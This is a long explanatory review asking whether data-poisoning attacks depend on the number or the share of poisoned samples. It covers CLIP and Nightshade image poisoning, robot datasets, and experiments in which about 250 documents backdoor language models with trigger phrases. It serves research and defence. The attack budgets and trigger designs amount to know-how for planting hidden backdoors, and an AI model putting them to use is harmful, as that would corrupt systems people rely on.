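# How few poisoned samples suffice to shift models trained on large real-world datasets

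## What is data poisoning, and should it be measured by number or by percentage?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker adds corrupted examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. The attacker does not need direct access to the model. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The problem has grown with the datasets, because developers now train on far more text, images and video than anyone could check by hand.

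### How a sample changes a model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, software passes a small batch of samples through the model, computes a loss (a score for how far the outputs are from the desired ones), adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. One update usually changes very little, and the model's behaviour builds up over thousands or millions of updates. A *poisoned sample* is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. It affects the model through the same updates as a clean sample.

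Each use of a sample in a training update is one *exposure*, and exposures can far outnumber samples. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) trained image classifiers on the same 50,000 pictures 200 times, so its 500 poisoned pictures produced 100,000 exposures. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model with a single pass over the data, so each poisoned sample produced one exposure. Two studies could therefore report the same number of poisoned samples but differ two-hundredfold in exposures.

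Poison can enter at several stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model starts from random parameters and learns general patterns from a very large dataset, often scraped from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page may be able to contribute to it. *Fine-tuning* trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more selective dataset to teach it a particular task or way of responding. Developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on how practical this route is. In *fleet learning*, a company gathers recordings from cars or robots already in use, retrains the model they share, and sends the new version back to the machines. Some of the training data then comes from streets and homes the company does not control.

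### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and indiscriminate poisoning

A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*. A backdoored street-sign classifier might classify every ordinary stop sign correctly but label a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. Routine tests can miss this because they don't include the sticker. Triggers can be phrases, patches of pixels or physical objects. NIST describes work on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

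*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's output for one chosen input or concept, such as a single photograph, without using a trigger. It can be brittle. In one attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested, flipping the target photograph left to right cut the success rate from 92% to 7%.

*Indiscriminate poisoning*, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make the model worse in general, so developers can usually detect it by watching ordinary accuracy figures.

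Researchers usually measure backdoors and targeted attacks by their *attack success rate*, the fraction of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. *State Backdoor* (2026), a study of robot arms, counts a success whenever the trigger makes the robot fail its task. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports how often the robot carries out a different, multi-step task of the attacker's choosing. This is a much more demanding test, so similar percentages in the two studies would not mean that the attacks were similar.

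### Count and share

The *poison count*, m, is the number of distinct poisoned samples in the training set. The *poison share*, m/N, is that count divided by the total number of training samples, N. For a single dataset, either figure gives the other, but the choice between them matters a great deal when someone applies a result from a small dataset to a large one. The table compares 250 samples, the number of documents with which Souly and colleagues backdoored language models of several sizes, with 0.1%, a share they cite from earlier work on pretraining.

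| Training samples (N) | 250 samples as a share of N | Samples needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 2.5% | 10 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 10 thousand |
| 10 billion | 0.0000025% | 10 million |

The two measures give the same number of poisoned samples when the dataset has 250,000 samples. At other sizes, the ratio between them changes in proportion to the size of the dataset. If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the data, enlarging the dataset is a defence, because few attackers could place ten million samples. If it needs a fixed number, enlarging the dataset doesn't protect the model, and Souly and colleagues argue that it even helps the attacker, who has more places to plant the same few samples.

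A percentage also depends on which samples are counted in the total. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class in a thousand-class image dataset would control only 0.01% of the whole dataset. Within that class, however, there would be only nine clean images for each poisoned one. Clean samples that contain the same cue or scenario as the poison, but pair it with the correct response, are *competing clean data*. Their number can matter more than N. According to NIST, an attack on a whole subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features, requires poison in proportion to the size of that subpopulation.

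Other clean data may do nothing to oppose the poison, and some of it strengthens the poison's effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, 500 of which carried a white corner patch and the false label "7". At first the patch made the classifier misread 9.8% of test digits from other classes as sevens. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. The poison count stayed at 500 and its share fell, but the misreading rate rose to 60.5%. They attribute the rise to the contrast between digits with and without the patch, from which the model could learn to associate the patch with the label. None of the 9,000 added digits competed with the poison in the sense defined above, because none showed the patch with a correct label.

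### Why percentages became the usual measure

The habit of counting in percentages is older than deep learning. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber described a dataset in which a fraction η of the values comes from some other, possibly hostile, source. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, sets out what follows for a simple case: estimating the centre of a bell-shaped population with a standard deviation of one by taking the median of n values. Leaving constants aside, the error is at most about

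1/√n + η.

The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as data accumulates, but the η term does not. With 1% contamination and 10,000 values, both terms equal 0.01. With a million values, sampling error drops to 0.001, but the contamination term is still 0.01. Contamination enters the formula only as a fraction, so the fraction was the natural thing to report.

Learning theory also measures corruption as a proportion of the data. In Leslie Valiant's malicious-noise model of 1985, an adversary has a fixed probability of being able to replace each training example. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this noise rate in effect limits how low any learning algorithm's error can go. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) notes that when Huber's adversary can inspect the sample before adding to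 it, security researchers call this data poisoning.

Security research reported poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that adding 3% poisoned data could raise a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 23%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) framed indiscriminate poisoning in terms of how much damage an attacker could do with 1% of the data, and noted that targeted attacks need less control over the training set. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and grouped attacks by whether they used up to 10% of the training set, up to 30%, or more.

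Percentage is still a sensible measure for indiscriminate poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the text used to pretrain language models and measured the relative rise in perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts clean text. The rise approximately followed a power law, Cε^a, but C and a varied with model size and training length.

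But a lower bound on *average* error is of little use for judging a backdoor, because if the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary data, a model can respond to it wrongly every time and keep its average error nearly unchanged. Kamath's survey also includes an example showing that the fraction of bad data is not always what matters, even in simple statistics. The median resists a small contaminated fraction, but one sufficiently extreme value can move the mean as far as an adversary likes, however many good values there are. Whether the fraction determines the damage depends on how the data is processed and on the kind of damage.

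### An early test of the percentage

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned samples determines an attack's success. Their benchmark appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at a conference in 2021. It is now dated because its networks and pictures were small, but it showed early that percentage, the usual unit, was unreliable. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the poison share at exactly 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 pictures to the full 50,000. The number of poisoned pictures rose from 5 to 500. They ran four published attacks, each in a set-up close to its original one, and retrained the model many times with randomly drawn targets. If the percentage determined success, the success rate would stay the same across each row below.

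| Attack | 5 poisoned of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (targeted) | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (targeted) | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

The standard errors are as large as about seven percentage points, so chance cannot explain the larger changes. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 10% until the set held 200 poisoned pictures, then rose to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500.

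That looks like a threshold in the number of poisoned samples, but the design can't prove it because the amount of clean data grew along with that number. The convex polytope attack is a reason not to simply replace percentage with number. Its success fell by three quarters as the number of poisoned pictures grew a hundredfold, possibly because more clean pictures of the correct class were added too. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with all four attacks in one common set-up, success was mostly low and followed no steady trend.

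The benchmark also tested different numbers of poisoned pictures in a training set of 2,500, with an attacker who knew the model. Feature collision succeeded 23% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and 93% of the time with 250. The hidden-trigger backdoor never succeeded more than 10% of the time. The benchmark thus shows that a percentage is not enough to describe an attacker's budget, but it does not establish that a fixed count is enough.

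### What counts as one sample

In an image collection, a sample is a picture, but in robot data it could be an episode or a single frame. Robots learn from *demonstrations*, which are recorded episodes of a task, usually performed by a person using remote control. Each episode consists of many frames. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, includes a real-world dataset of 1,800 episodes, which contain 1,611,841 frames and last 17.91 hours in total. 250 poisoned episodes would make up 14% of this dataset, while 250 poisoned frames would make up 0.016%, or ten seconds of recording. Driving data has the same ambiguity, since a system that detects objects may learn from single frames while one that plans a route through traffic learns from clips.

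Episodes are also unequal units because their lengths vary. They average about 36 seconds in RoboDojo and 59 seconds in the 32,518-episode household dataset of *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026). The 134,806 episodes in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) average about 95 seconds, and some run to 469 seconds. Counting frames accounts for length, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 900 frames of one scene teach a model much less variety than 900 scenes.

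Percentages tend to hide all this. Eighteen typical episodes from RoboDojo are 1% of its episodes and also about 1% of its frames, so a researcher can report "1%" without saying which was meant. Studies of *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, mostly report percentages. *AttackVLA* (2025) defines its poisoning rate over whole demonstrations. *State Backdoor* poisons 10% of its samples, each a 30-second video with an instruction and a record of the arm's positions. The headline figure in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* is 1%, which would mean 18 episodes in a dataset the size of RoboDojo's and about 1,350 in the largest one above. The percentages of episodes and frames differ when an attacker alters only part of an episode, as in *SilentDrift* (2026), which poisons selected phases of a movement and leaves the other frames clean.

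A poison count for robot or driving data therefore means little without its unit and, preferably, the number of exposures. The question is then whether a nearly fixed number of poisoned samples can change a model regardless of dataset size, and whether that would hold for driving and robot manipulation, where developers deliberately give rare scenarios extra weight in training.

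## How few poisoned images have changed models trained on web-scale image data?

Some of the earliest evidence that a handful of poisoned samples among millions can change a model came from models trained on pictures and their captions. The best-known of these is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs from the internet.

### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. Each list can be treated as a direction in space, so the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are. During training, the software takes a batch of pairs (1,024 in several of the experiments below) and adjusts both encoders so that each picture's embedding moves towards that of its own caption and away from those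 of the other captions in the batch. For picture j, the loss is

−log( exp(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk/τ) ),

where s_jk is the similarity between picture j and caption k, and τ controls how heavily the loss weighs small differences in similarity. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. A matching term does the same for each caption and the pictures in the batch. The general method is known as contrastive learning.

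A trained model can classify pictures without further training. It embeds phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers usually test this *zero-shot* classification on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An attacker can change the result for one photograph just by moving its embedding towards captions of the wrong class.

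### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-type models on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million pairs, and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a photograph collection. For targeted poisoning, they picked a photograph and a wrong ImageNet class at random, then added the photograph to the training set with different captions that mentioned that class. They varied the captions because training can lower the loss by moving either the photograph's embedding or the caption's, and moving the photograph's is simpler when it is paired with many different captions.

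They inserted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs per target. Several unrelated targets could share one training set, so they needed to train only 32 models. With just three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, the models assigned the photograph to the chosen class 40% of the time. Those three pairs made up 0.0001% of the dataset, a thousandth of the share that an earlier attack on a different kind of training had needed. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

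The training runs passed over the data 30 times, so three poisoned pairs gave 90 exposures. The attack was also made easier by the choice of target photographs. They came from a validation set, which developers keep out of training, so the training data probably contained no correctly captioned copies to compete with the poison.

A backdoor is harder to teach than an attack on a single photograph, because the model has to respond to the trigger on any picture. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image as the trigger, and trained 32 models for each of three poison counts between 150 and 1,500. With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time. The attack on a single photograph reached a similar success rate with a hundredth as many poisoned samples.

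### Changing the size of the dataset

Carlini and Terzis also ran the most direct test of the fixed-number idea in this part of the literature, varying the dataset's size while keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed. They could not train on larger datasets, so they cut Conceptual Captions down to as few as 50,000 pairs. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pictures, it stayed strong up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million.

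They suggest that once the model has seen the poison more than some threshold number of times, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. The results with 300 pictures fit this. But 75 pictures were enough for a million pairs and too few for two million, so the threshold must rise with the amount of clean data, at least over that range. It is unknown whether 300 pictures would also become too few at 30 million or 300 million pairs.

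Carlini and Terzis trained eight models for each point and calculated a *backdoor z-score*, which measures how much more similar the embeddings of two pictures become when both carry the patch. They did not measure attack success rate, because that would have required training far more models. In one poisoned model, two ordinary pictures typically had a similarity of 0.1, while two patched pictures had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. Pictures with similar embeddings usually get the same label, so the z-score is informative, but it doesn't show whether that label is the one the attacker wanted. A flat z-score is therefore weaker evidence than a flat success rate would be.

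The number also depended on the model and the trigger, so "about 300" applies to one kind of patch and one model trained on one dataset. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. With 75 poisoned pictures, a patch always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, but a patch in varying positions had almost no effect. With more poisoned pictures, varying the position made the backdoor much stronger.

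### Fifteen pairs in fifteen million

The comparison between the two datasets fits poorly with the idea that a fixed number of poisoned samples suffices whatever the dataset's size. Fifteen poisoned pairs in the 15-million-pair YFCC subset succeeded 20% of the time, half as often as three pairs in 3 million. The poisoned share was 0.0001% in both cases. If the share determined success, the two rates should have been equal, and if the count determined it, fifteen pairs should have done better than three. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison, which is reasonable if poisoning is measured by share but less so if it is measured by count.

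Chance might explain part of the 20-point gap. If each rate comes from 32 yes-or-no results, the standard errors are about nine and seven percentage points, and the gap is less than two standard errors of the difference, so the true rates could be equal. Equal rates would still support the percentage rule, because under a fixed-number rule fifteen pairs would do clearly better.

Another possibility is that YFCC is harder to poison for reasons unrelated to its size. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared a million pairs from YFCC with a million from Conceptual Captions. They used a word or a sentence as the backdoor trigger and measured how often a search containing it returned a picture from the attacker's chosen class among the first five or ten results. To pass 80%, they needed 50 to 75 poisoned samples with Conceptual Captions, while with YFCC they needed 75 for the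 word and 250 for the sentence. They attribute the difference to YFCC's noisier captions, which make any association harder to learn.

That explanation works less well for attacks on a single photograph, the kind Carlini and Terzis compared. When Yao and colleagues ran an older single-photograph attack as a baseline, it succeeded on 15 of 24 photographs with Conceptual Captions and 16 of 24 with YFCC. Noise may have contributed to the poor result at 15 million pairs, but these similar success rates give little reason to think it was the main cause. Carlini and Terzis changed the collection, its size and the poison count together, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the three. Training on random subsets of YFCC, with fifteen poisoned pairs in each, would have been more informative.

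### Letting the poison grow with the dataset

Yao and colleagues instead tested the effect of dataset size by holding the poison share fixed as the dataset grew. Their attack uses captions that they select and rewrite to fit the wrong class more closely. In the main experiment, they paired each of 24 photographs with 35 such captions in a dataset of a million image-caption pairs, and 23 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Adding more captions per photograph helped little.

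When the share of poisoned samples was held fixed, attack success rose quickly with their number and then levelled off. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the number matters more than the share. The rise is evidence against success depending on the share alone, and it agrees with what Schwarzschild and colleagues saw for three of their four attacks on small images.

As in that earlier benchmark, the clean data grew along with the poison, so the test doesn't show that a constant number of poisoned images would work equally well. The plateau is also hard to interpret, because success rates can't rise much further once nearly every attack works.

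These attacks begin to succeed early in training. Attacks on single photographs reached 50% success by the second of ten passes over the data, when each photograph had contributed about 70 exposures. The three-pair attack of Carlini and Terzis reached 40% success after 90 exposures. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the models and training settings differed.

### Larger datasets and later replications

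The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs. The researchers simulated an attacker who could replace pictures on lapsed websites but could not edit the captions. They replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned the wrong class with copies of one photograph, then trained a single model for 32 passes over the dataset. The model assigned six of ten target photographs to the attacker's chosen classes. In a second test with the same number of poisoned images, nine of ten harmless photographs set off a filter for explicit images.

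A thousand samples are 0.00025% of that dataset, so poisoning 1% or even 0.01% of the data is unnecessary at this scale. But the researchers tried only one poison count, so we can't tell whether 50 copies would have worked as well or 1,000 was near the minimum. Each success rate is also based on just ten photographs in one model, so a single photograph changes it by ten percentage points.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the patch backdoor on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online. With 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, or about 230 images, the backdoor worked 100% of the time, compared with about 50% in the original study. At the same percentage, it also worked 100% of the time on a larger dataset, Conceptual 12M, and 96.9% of the time on RedCaps. Because the number of poisoned images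 rose with dataset size, these results cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

| Study | What the poison targets | Training pairs | Poison count | Poison share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | One photograph | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | One photograph | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues | One photograph | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 96% |
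| *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* | One photograph | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Any picture with a patch | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Any picture with a patch | 2.3 million | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% |

The last two rows show why results from different studies are hard to compare. The two teams used the same type of image encoder and poisoned the same share of the data, but their training settings differed, and one success rate is twice the other. When Huang and colleagues switched to another common image encoder, they used ten times as much poison to get the patch to work reliably. Less conspicuous triggers, such as a colour filter or a faint overlay, also took about 0.1% of the data. These differences are as large as any attributed to dataset size in the experiments.

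Huang and colleagues also found what looks like an accidental backdoor. Conceptual Captions contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Starting from one of the pictures, they searched for a pattern that would make the model match other images to that caption. The pattern worked on 92% of test images in their model, and a similar one worked on 99% in a publicly released model trained on Conceptual 12M. Searches for an ordinary class, great white sharks, produced patterns that worked only 45% and 13% of the time. Those searches started from random values rather than a real picture, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that a few hundred repeated pictures can create a backdoor without any attacker.

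Evidence from datasets the size of CLIP's own is still scarce, mainly because training on them takes so much computing power. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 hours of processor time for each model trained on 3 million pairs and 600 hours for each trained on 15 million. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also used 3 million pairs because of limited computing power, and noted that many recent studies work at a similar scale.

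### Image generators and the number of pictures per concept

*Diffusion* image generators learn to turn random noise into a picture, step by step, guided by a written prompt. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried to corrupt such models one concept at a time, so that a request for a dog, for example, would produce a cat. The poisoning is targeted at a whole concept rather than a single photograph, so the poisoned images compete with many clean ones in the training data.

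Shan and colleagues argue that the attack is feasible because of *concept sparsity*, meaning that only a small part of even an enormous dataset concerns any particular concept. They measured this in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million image-caption pairs that developers often use to train image generators. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept and counted the pairs that mentioned it. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000. When they also counted pairs about closely related concepts, such as "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog", more than 92% of concepts still each accounted for less than 0.2% of the dataset.

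| Concept | Pairs that mention it | Pairs about it or related concepts | The second figure as a number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| Night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 10.1 million |
| Dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| Fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| Anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 216,000 |
| Alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 |

Shan and colleagues report percentages that imply tens of thousands to millions of samples for each popular noun, although they describe the number of samples per concept as "on the order of thousands". That description may be true of obscure nouns.

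Shan and colleagues began with a simple attack that paired pictures of one thing with captions about another, and tested it on 121 objects and art styles. It needed 500 to 1,000 mislabelled samples. They then made a stronger version, called Nightshade, whose pictures look normal to people but have small alterations that make the model process them as a different concept. They also chose pictures and captions that were consistent with one another, so that the training updates would all push in the same direction. Ordinary web pictures vary much more, so their updates partly cancel out.

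With 50 of these optimised samples, the attack succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. With 100, it succeeded 85% of the time on Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open generator. These figures assume the attacker has a copy of the model's image-processing component. When the attacker had to work with a different model, the attack succeeded 72% to 90% of the time with 200 samples.

Shan and colleagues measured success by generating 1,000 pictures of the poisoned concept and counting those that an automatic classifier assigned to any other concept, whether or not it was the one the attacker had chosen. Up to 8% of pictures from clean models also met this criterion. Human judges generally rated the attacks as more successful than the classifier did.

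### How much clean data the generators saw

In the Nightshade experiments, Shan and colleagues trained one type of model from scratch, on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, which took eight days per model. The dataset held an average of 2,260 clean samples related to each target concept. Adding 500 simple mislabelled samples gave a success rate of 77%, and adding 1,000 gave 92%. The poison made up 0.05% to 0.1% of the dataset but equalled 22% to 44% of the clean samples for the concept. None of the experiments trained a model on hundreds of millions of images with the poison mixed in.

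For the other three models, including Stable Diffusion XL, they updated an already trained generator with new data. They give the amount of clean data in each update as 100,000 pairs in the main text and 50,000 in an appendix. The original training data had included an average of 986,000 samples related to each concept, but that training was finished before any poison was added. If the update had the same mix of subjects as a 600-million-pair dataset, 100,000 new pairs would contain only about 160 clean samples for an average target concept, so 100 poisoned samples would be a substantial number by comparison.

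The attack still had to overturn what the generator had already learned, and the simple version needed 750 poisoned samples for 85% success, somewhat more than in training from scratch. The test is realistic because developers update existing generators in this way. But it doesn't show whether 100 pictures could spoil a concept if a developer mixed them into the original 600 million.

In one Nightshade experiment, Shan and colleagues added increasing amounts of clean data related to the target concept and measured how many optimised samples the attack needed for 90% success. The number rose linearly with the related clean data and averaged about 2% of it. For this attack, the required number therefore depends on how many clean pictures relate to the concept, not on the size of the whole dataset. Presumably, adding pictures of dragons would help protect "dragon", while adding millions of pictures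 of buildings would do little.

If the 2% figure held at the scale of LAION-Aesthetic, spoiling "alien" would take about 1,400 optimised samples, "dragon" about 12,500 and "portrait" nearly 400,000. This extrapolates far beyond the tested range, from a model trained on a million pairs, and the true numbers could be quite different. But it is a reason not to assume that "fewer than 100 samples" holds for every concept and dataset. It also suggests counting the clean examples of each scenario in other fields, such as driving, where a rare scenario may have few. Similarly, Shan and colleagues found that rarer concepts were easier to spoil, and that counting related concepts predicted success better than counting a single word.

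Damaging the whole generator took many more poisoned samples. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 samples each, its image quality fell sharply even on unrelated prompts. On standard measures, it did worse than a generator from 2017. The attack used 25,000 poisoned samples alongside at most 100,000 clean ones, so at least 20% of the data in the update was poisoned.

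### Newer image generators

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of Nightshade's counts on a generator from 2025 or 2026, or a version that varies the size of the original training set. Researchers have instead looked for other ways to insert the poison. According to an overview in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), most attacks on image generators still target fine-tuning or earlier stages of training. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) also poisons a diffusion model without a trigger.

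Training has also changed since Nightshade. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers now often discard the captions found on the web and have a vision-language model write detailed new ones. An attacker who uploads a picture of a cat labelled "dog" would then achieve little, because the new caption would probably mention a cat. Wu and colleagues therefore studied pictures that cause the captioning model to write a wrong description. Only the pictures that the captioning model mislabels would help such an attacker, so the number uploaded could be well above the number that affects the generator.

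## How few poisoned documents have changed language models?

Few of the image experiments varied the amount of clean data while holding the poison count fixed, and none did so beyond three million samples. The best evidence on larger datasets comes from text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and three other institutions published results from 72 language models they had trained from scratch, on datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data gave models of every size a backdoor, but adding 100 did not work at any size.

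### The pretraining experiments

A language model learns to predict each token in a document from the tokens before it. Its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes roughly the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

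The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a short, unusual trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning. They scattered the documents randomly through the training data, and the model saw each one once.

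The model saw only 250 poisoned documents, once each, but the documents were fairly long. They averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish, for a total of about 420,000 tokens. That was still only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest run.

### How the researchers measured gibberish

*Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_T, the perplexity is

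exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p_t ).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. Perplexity is higher for random tokens than for fluent text, in which each word narrows down what can follow.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end of the excerpt, and calculated how much the trigger raised the average perplexity of the continuation. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably degraded. That threshold is a judgement about how the output reads, but with 250 or 500 poisoned documents the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, so a stricter threshold of 100 or 200 would have given the same result.

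This measure shows that the trigger badly disrupted the model's output on average, but not how often a user who typed the trigger would get gibberish (the attack success rate).

### What happened at each size

Anthropic published training curves from the study, and the last column of the table gives approximate readings from them.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor appeared |
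|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 0.007% to 0.0018% | 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 0.0021% to 0.0005% | 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–125 |

The smallest models were slightly harder to poison than the larger ones, even though poisoned documents made up a larger share of their training data, so the share did not determine success. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents and the standard amount of data, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by more than 400 in the three larger ones. With 500 poisoned documents, the final increases were all between about 355 and 460.

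The researchers tried only three poison counts, so they could have missed a change in the smallest number that works. If that number rose from 110 to 240 as models and datasets grew, 100 documents would still fail everywhere and 250 would still succeed everywhere. The training curves are more informative because they show when each backdoor appeared. They show no sign that the larger runs needed more poisoned documents, and if anything the number needed fell.

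When a model in a 500-document run saw its 250th poisoned document, it had seen half as much clean data as a model in a 250-document run had by its 250th. The curves show that the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in both runs, especially in the larger models.

### Separating model size from dataset size

In the main comparison, every larger model also had a larger dataset. Extra clean data might weaken the poison, but larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The constant poison count would then be a coincidence of the 20-to-1 ratio and would not hold at other ratios.

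The runs with half and twice the usual data help rule this out, because they vary the amount of clean data by a factor of four without changing the model. In both the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents for all three datasets, so the amount of clean data had little effect on that number over this range.

Two of these runs also allow a rough comparison between models of different sizes trained on similar amounts of data. The 600-million-parameter model in the double-data run was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model in the half-data run on 20 billion. The larger model seems to have needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents, but these readings are too approximate to support more than a suspicion that larger models are easier to poison.

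A factor of four is much less than the 43-fold range across the whole study. The study included no 600-million-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which would have been the hardest test of the idea that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. This gap matters in practice because developers often train small models on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

### A more specific behaviour

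Gibberish is a crude goal, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published saved copies from different points in its training, so the researchers could resume training halfway through instead of starting from scratch.

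The researchers trained models for 300 updates of 1,024 samples each and varied the poison share between models from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 300 poisoned samples to about 15,000. Models with a lower share saw much more clean data before reaching a given number of poisoned samples, but models that had seen the same number had similar attack success rates.

They also varied how the poison was spread across batches. Whether poisoned samples appeared in every batch or only in every second or fifth batch made no difference to the number needed. But when poisoned samples made up 50% of a batch instead of 10%, the model had to see more of them before the backdoor worked.

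This might happen because denser batches spread the same number of poisoned samples over fewer updates. The model makes one update per batch, and a thousand poisoned samples are spread over about ten batches at a density of 10%, but only about two at 50%. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates to learn, and that extra poisoned samples within one update are partly wasted. They did not test this explanation separately. They also expect such crowding to be rare in real attacks, which is reasonable when 250 documents are scattered among billions of tokens.

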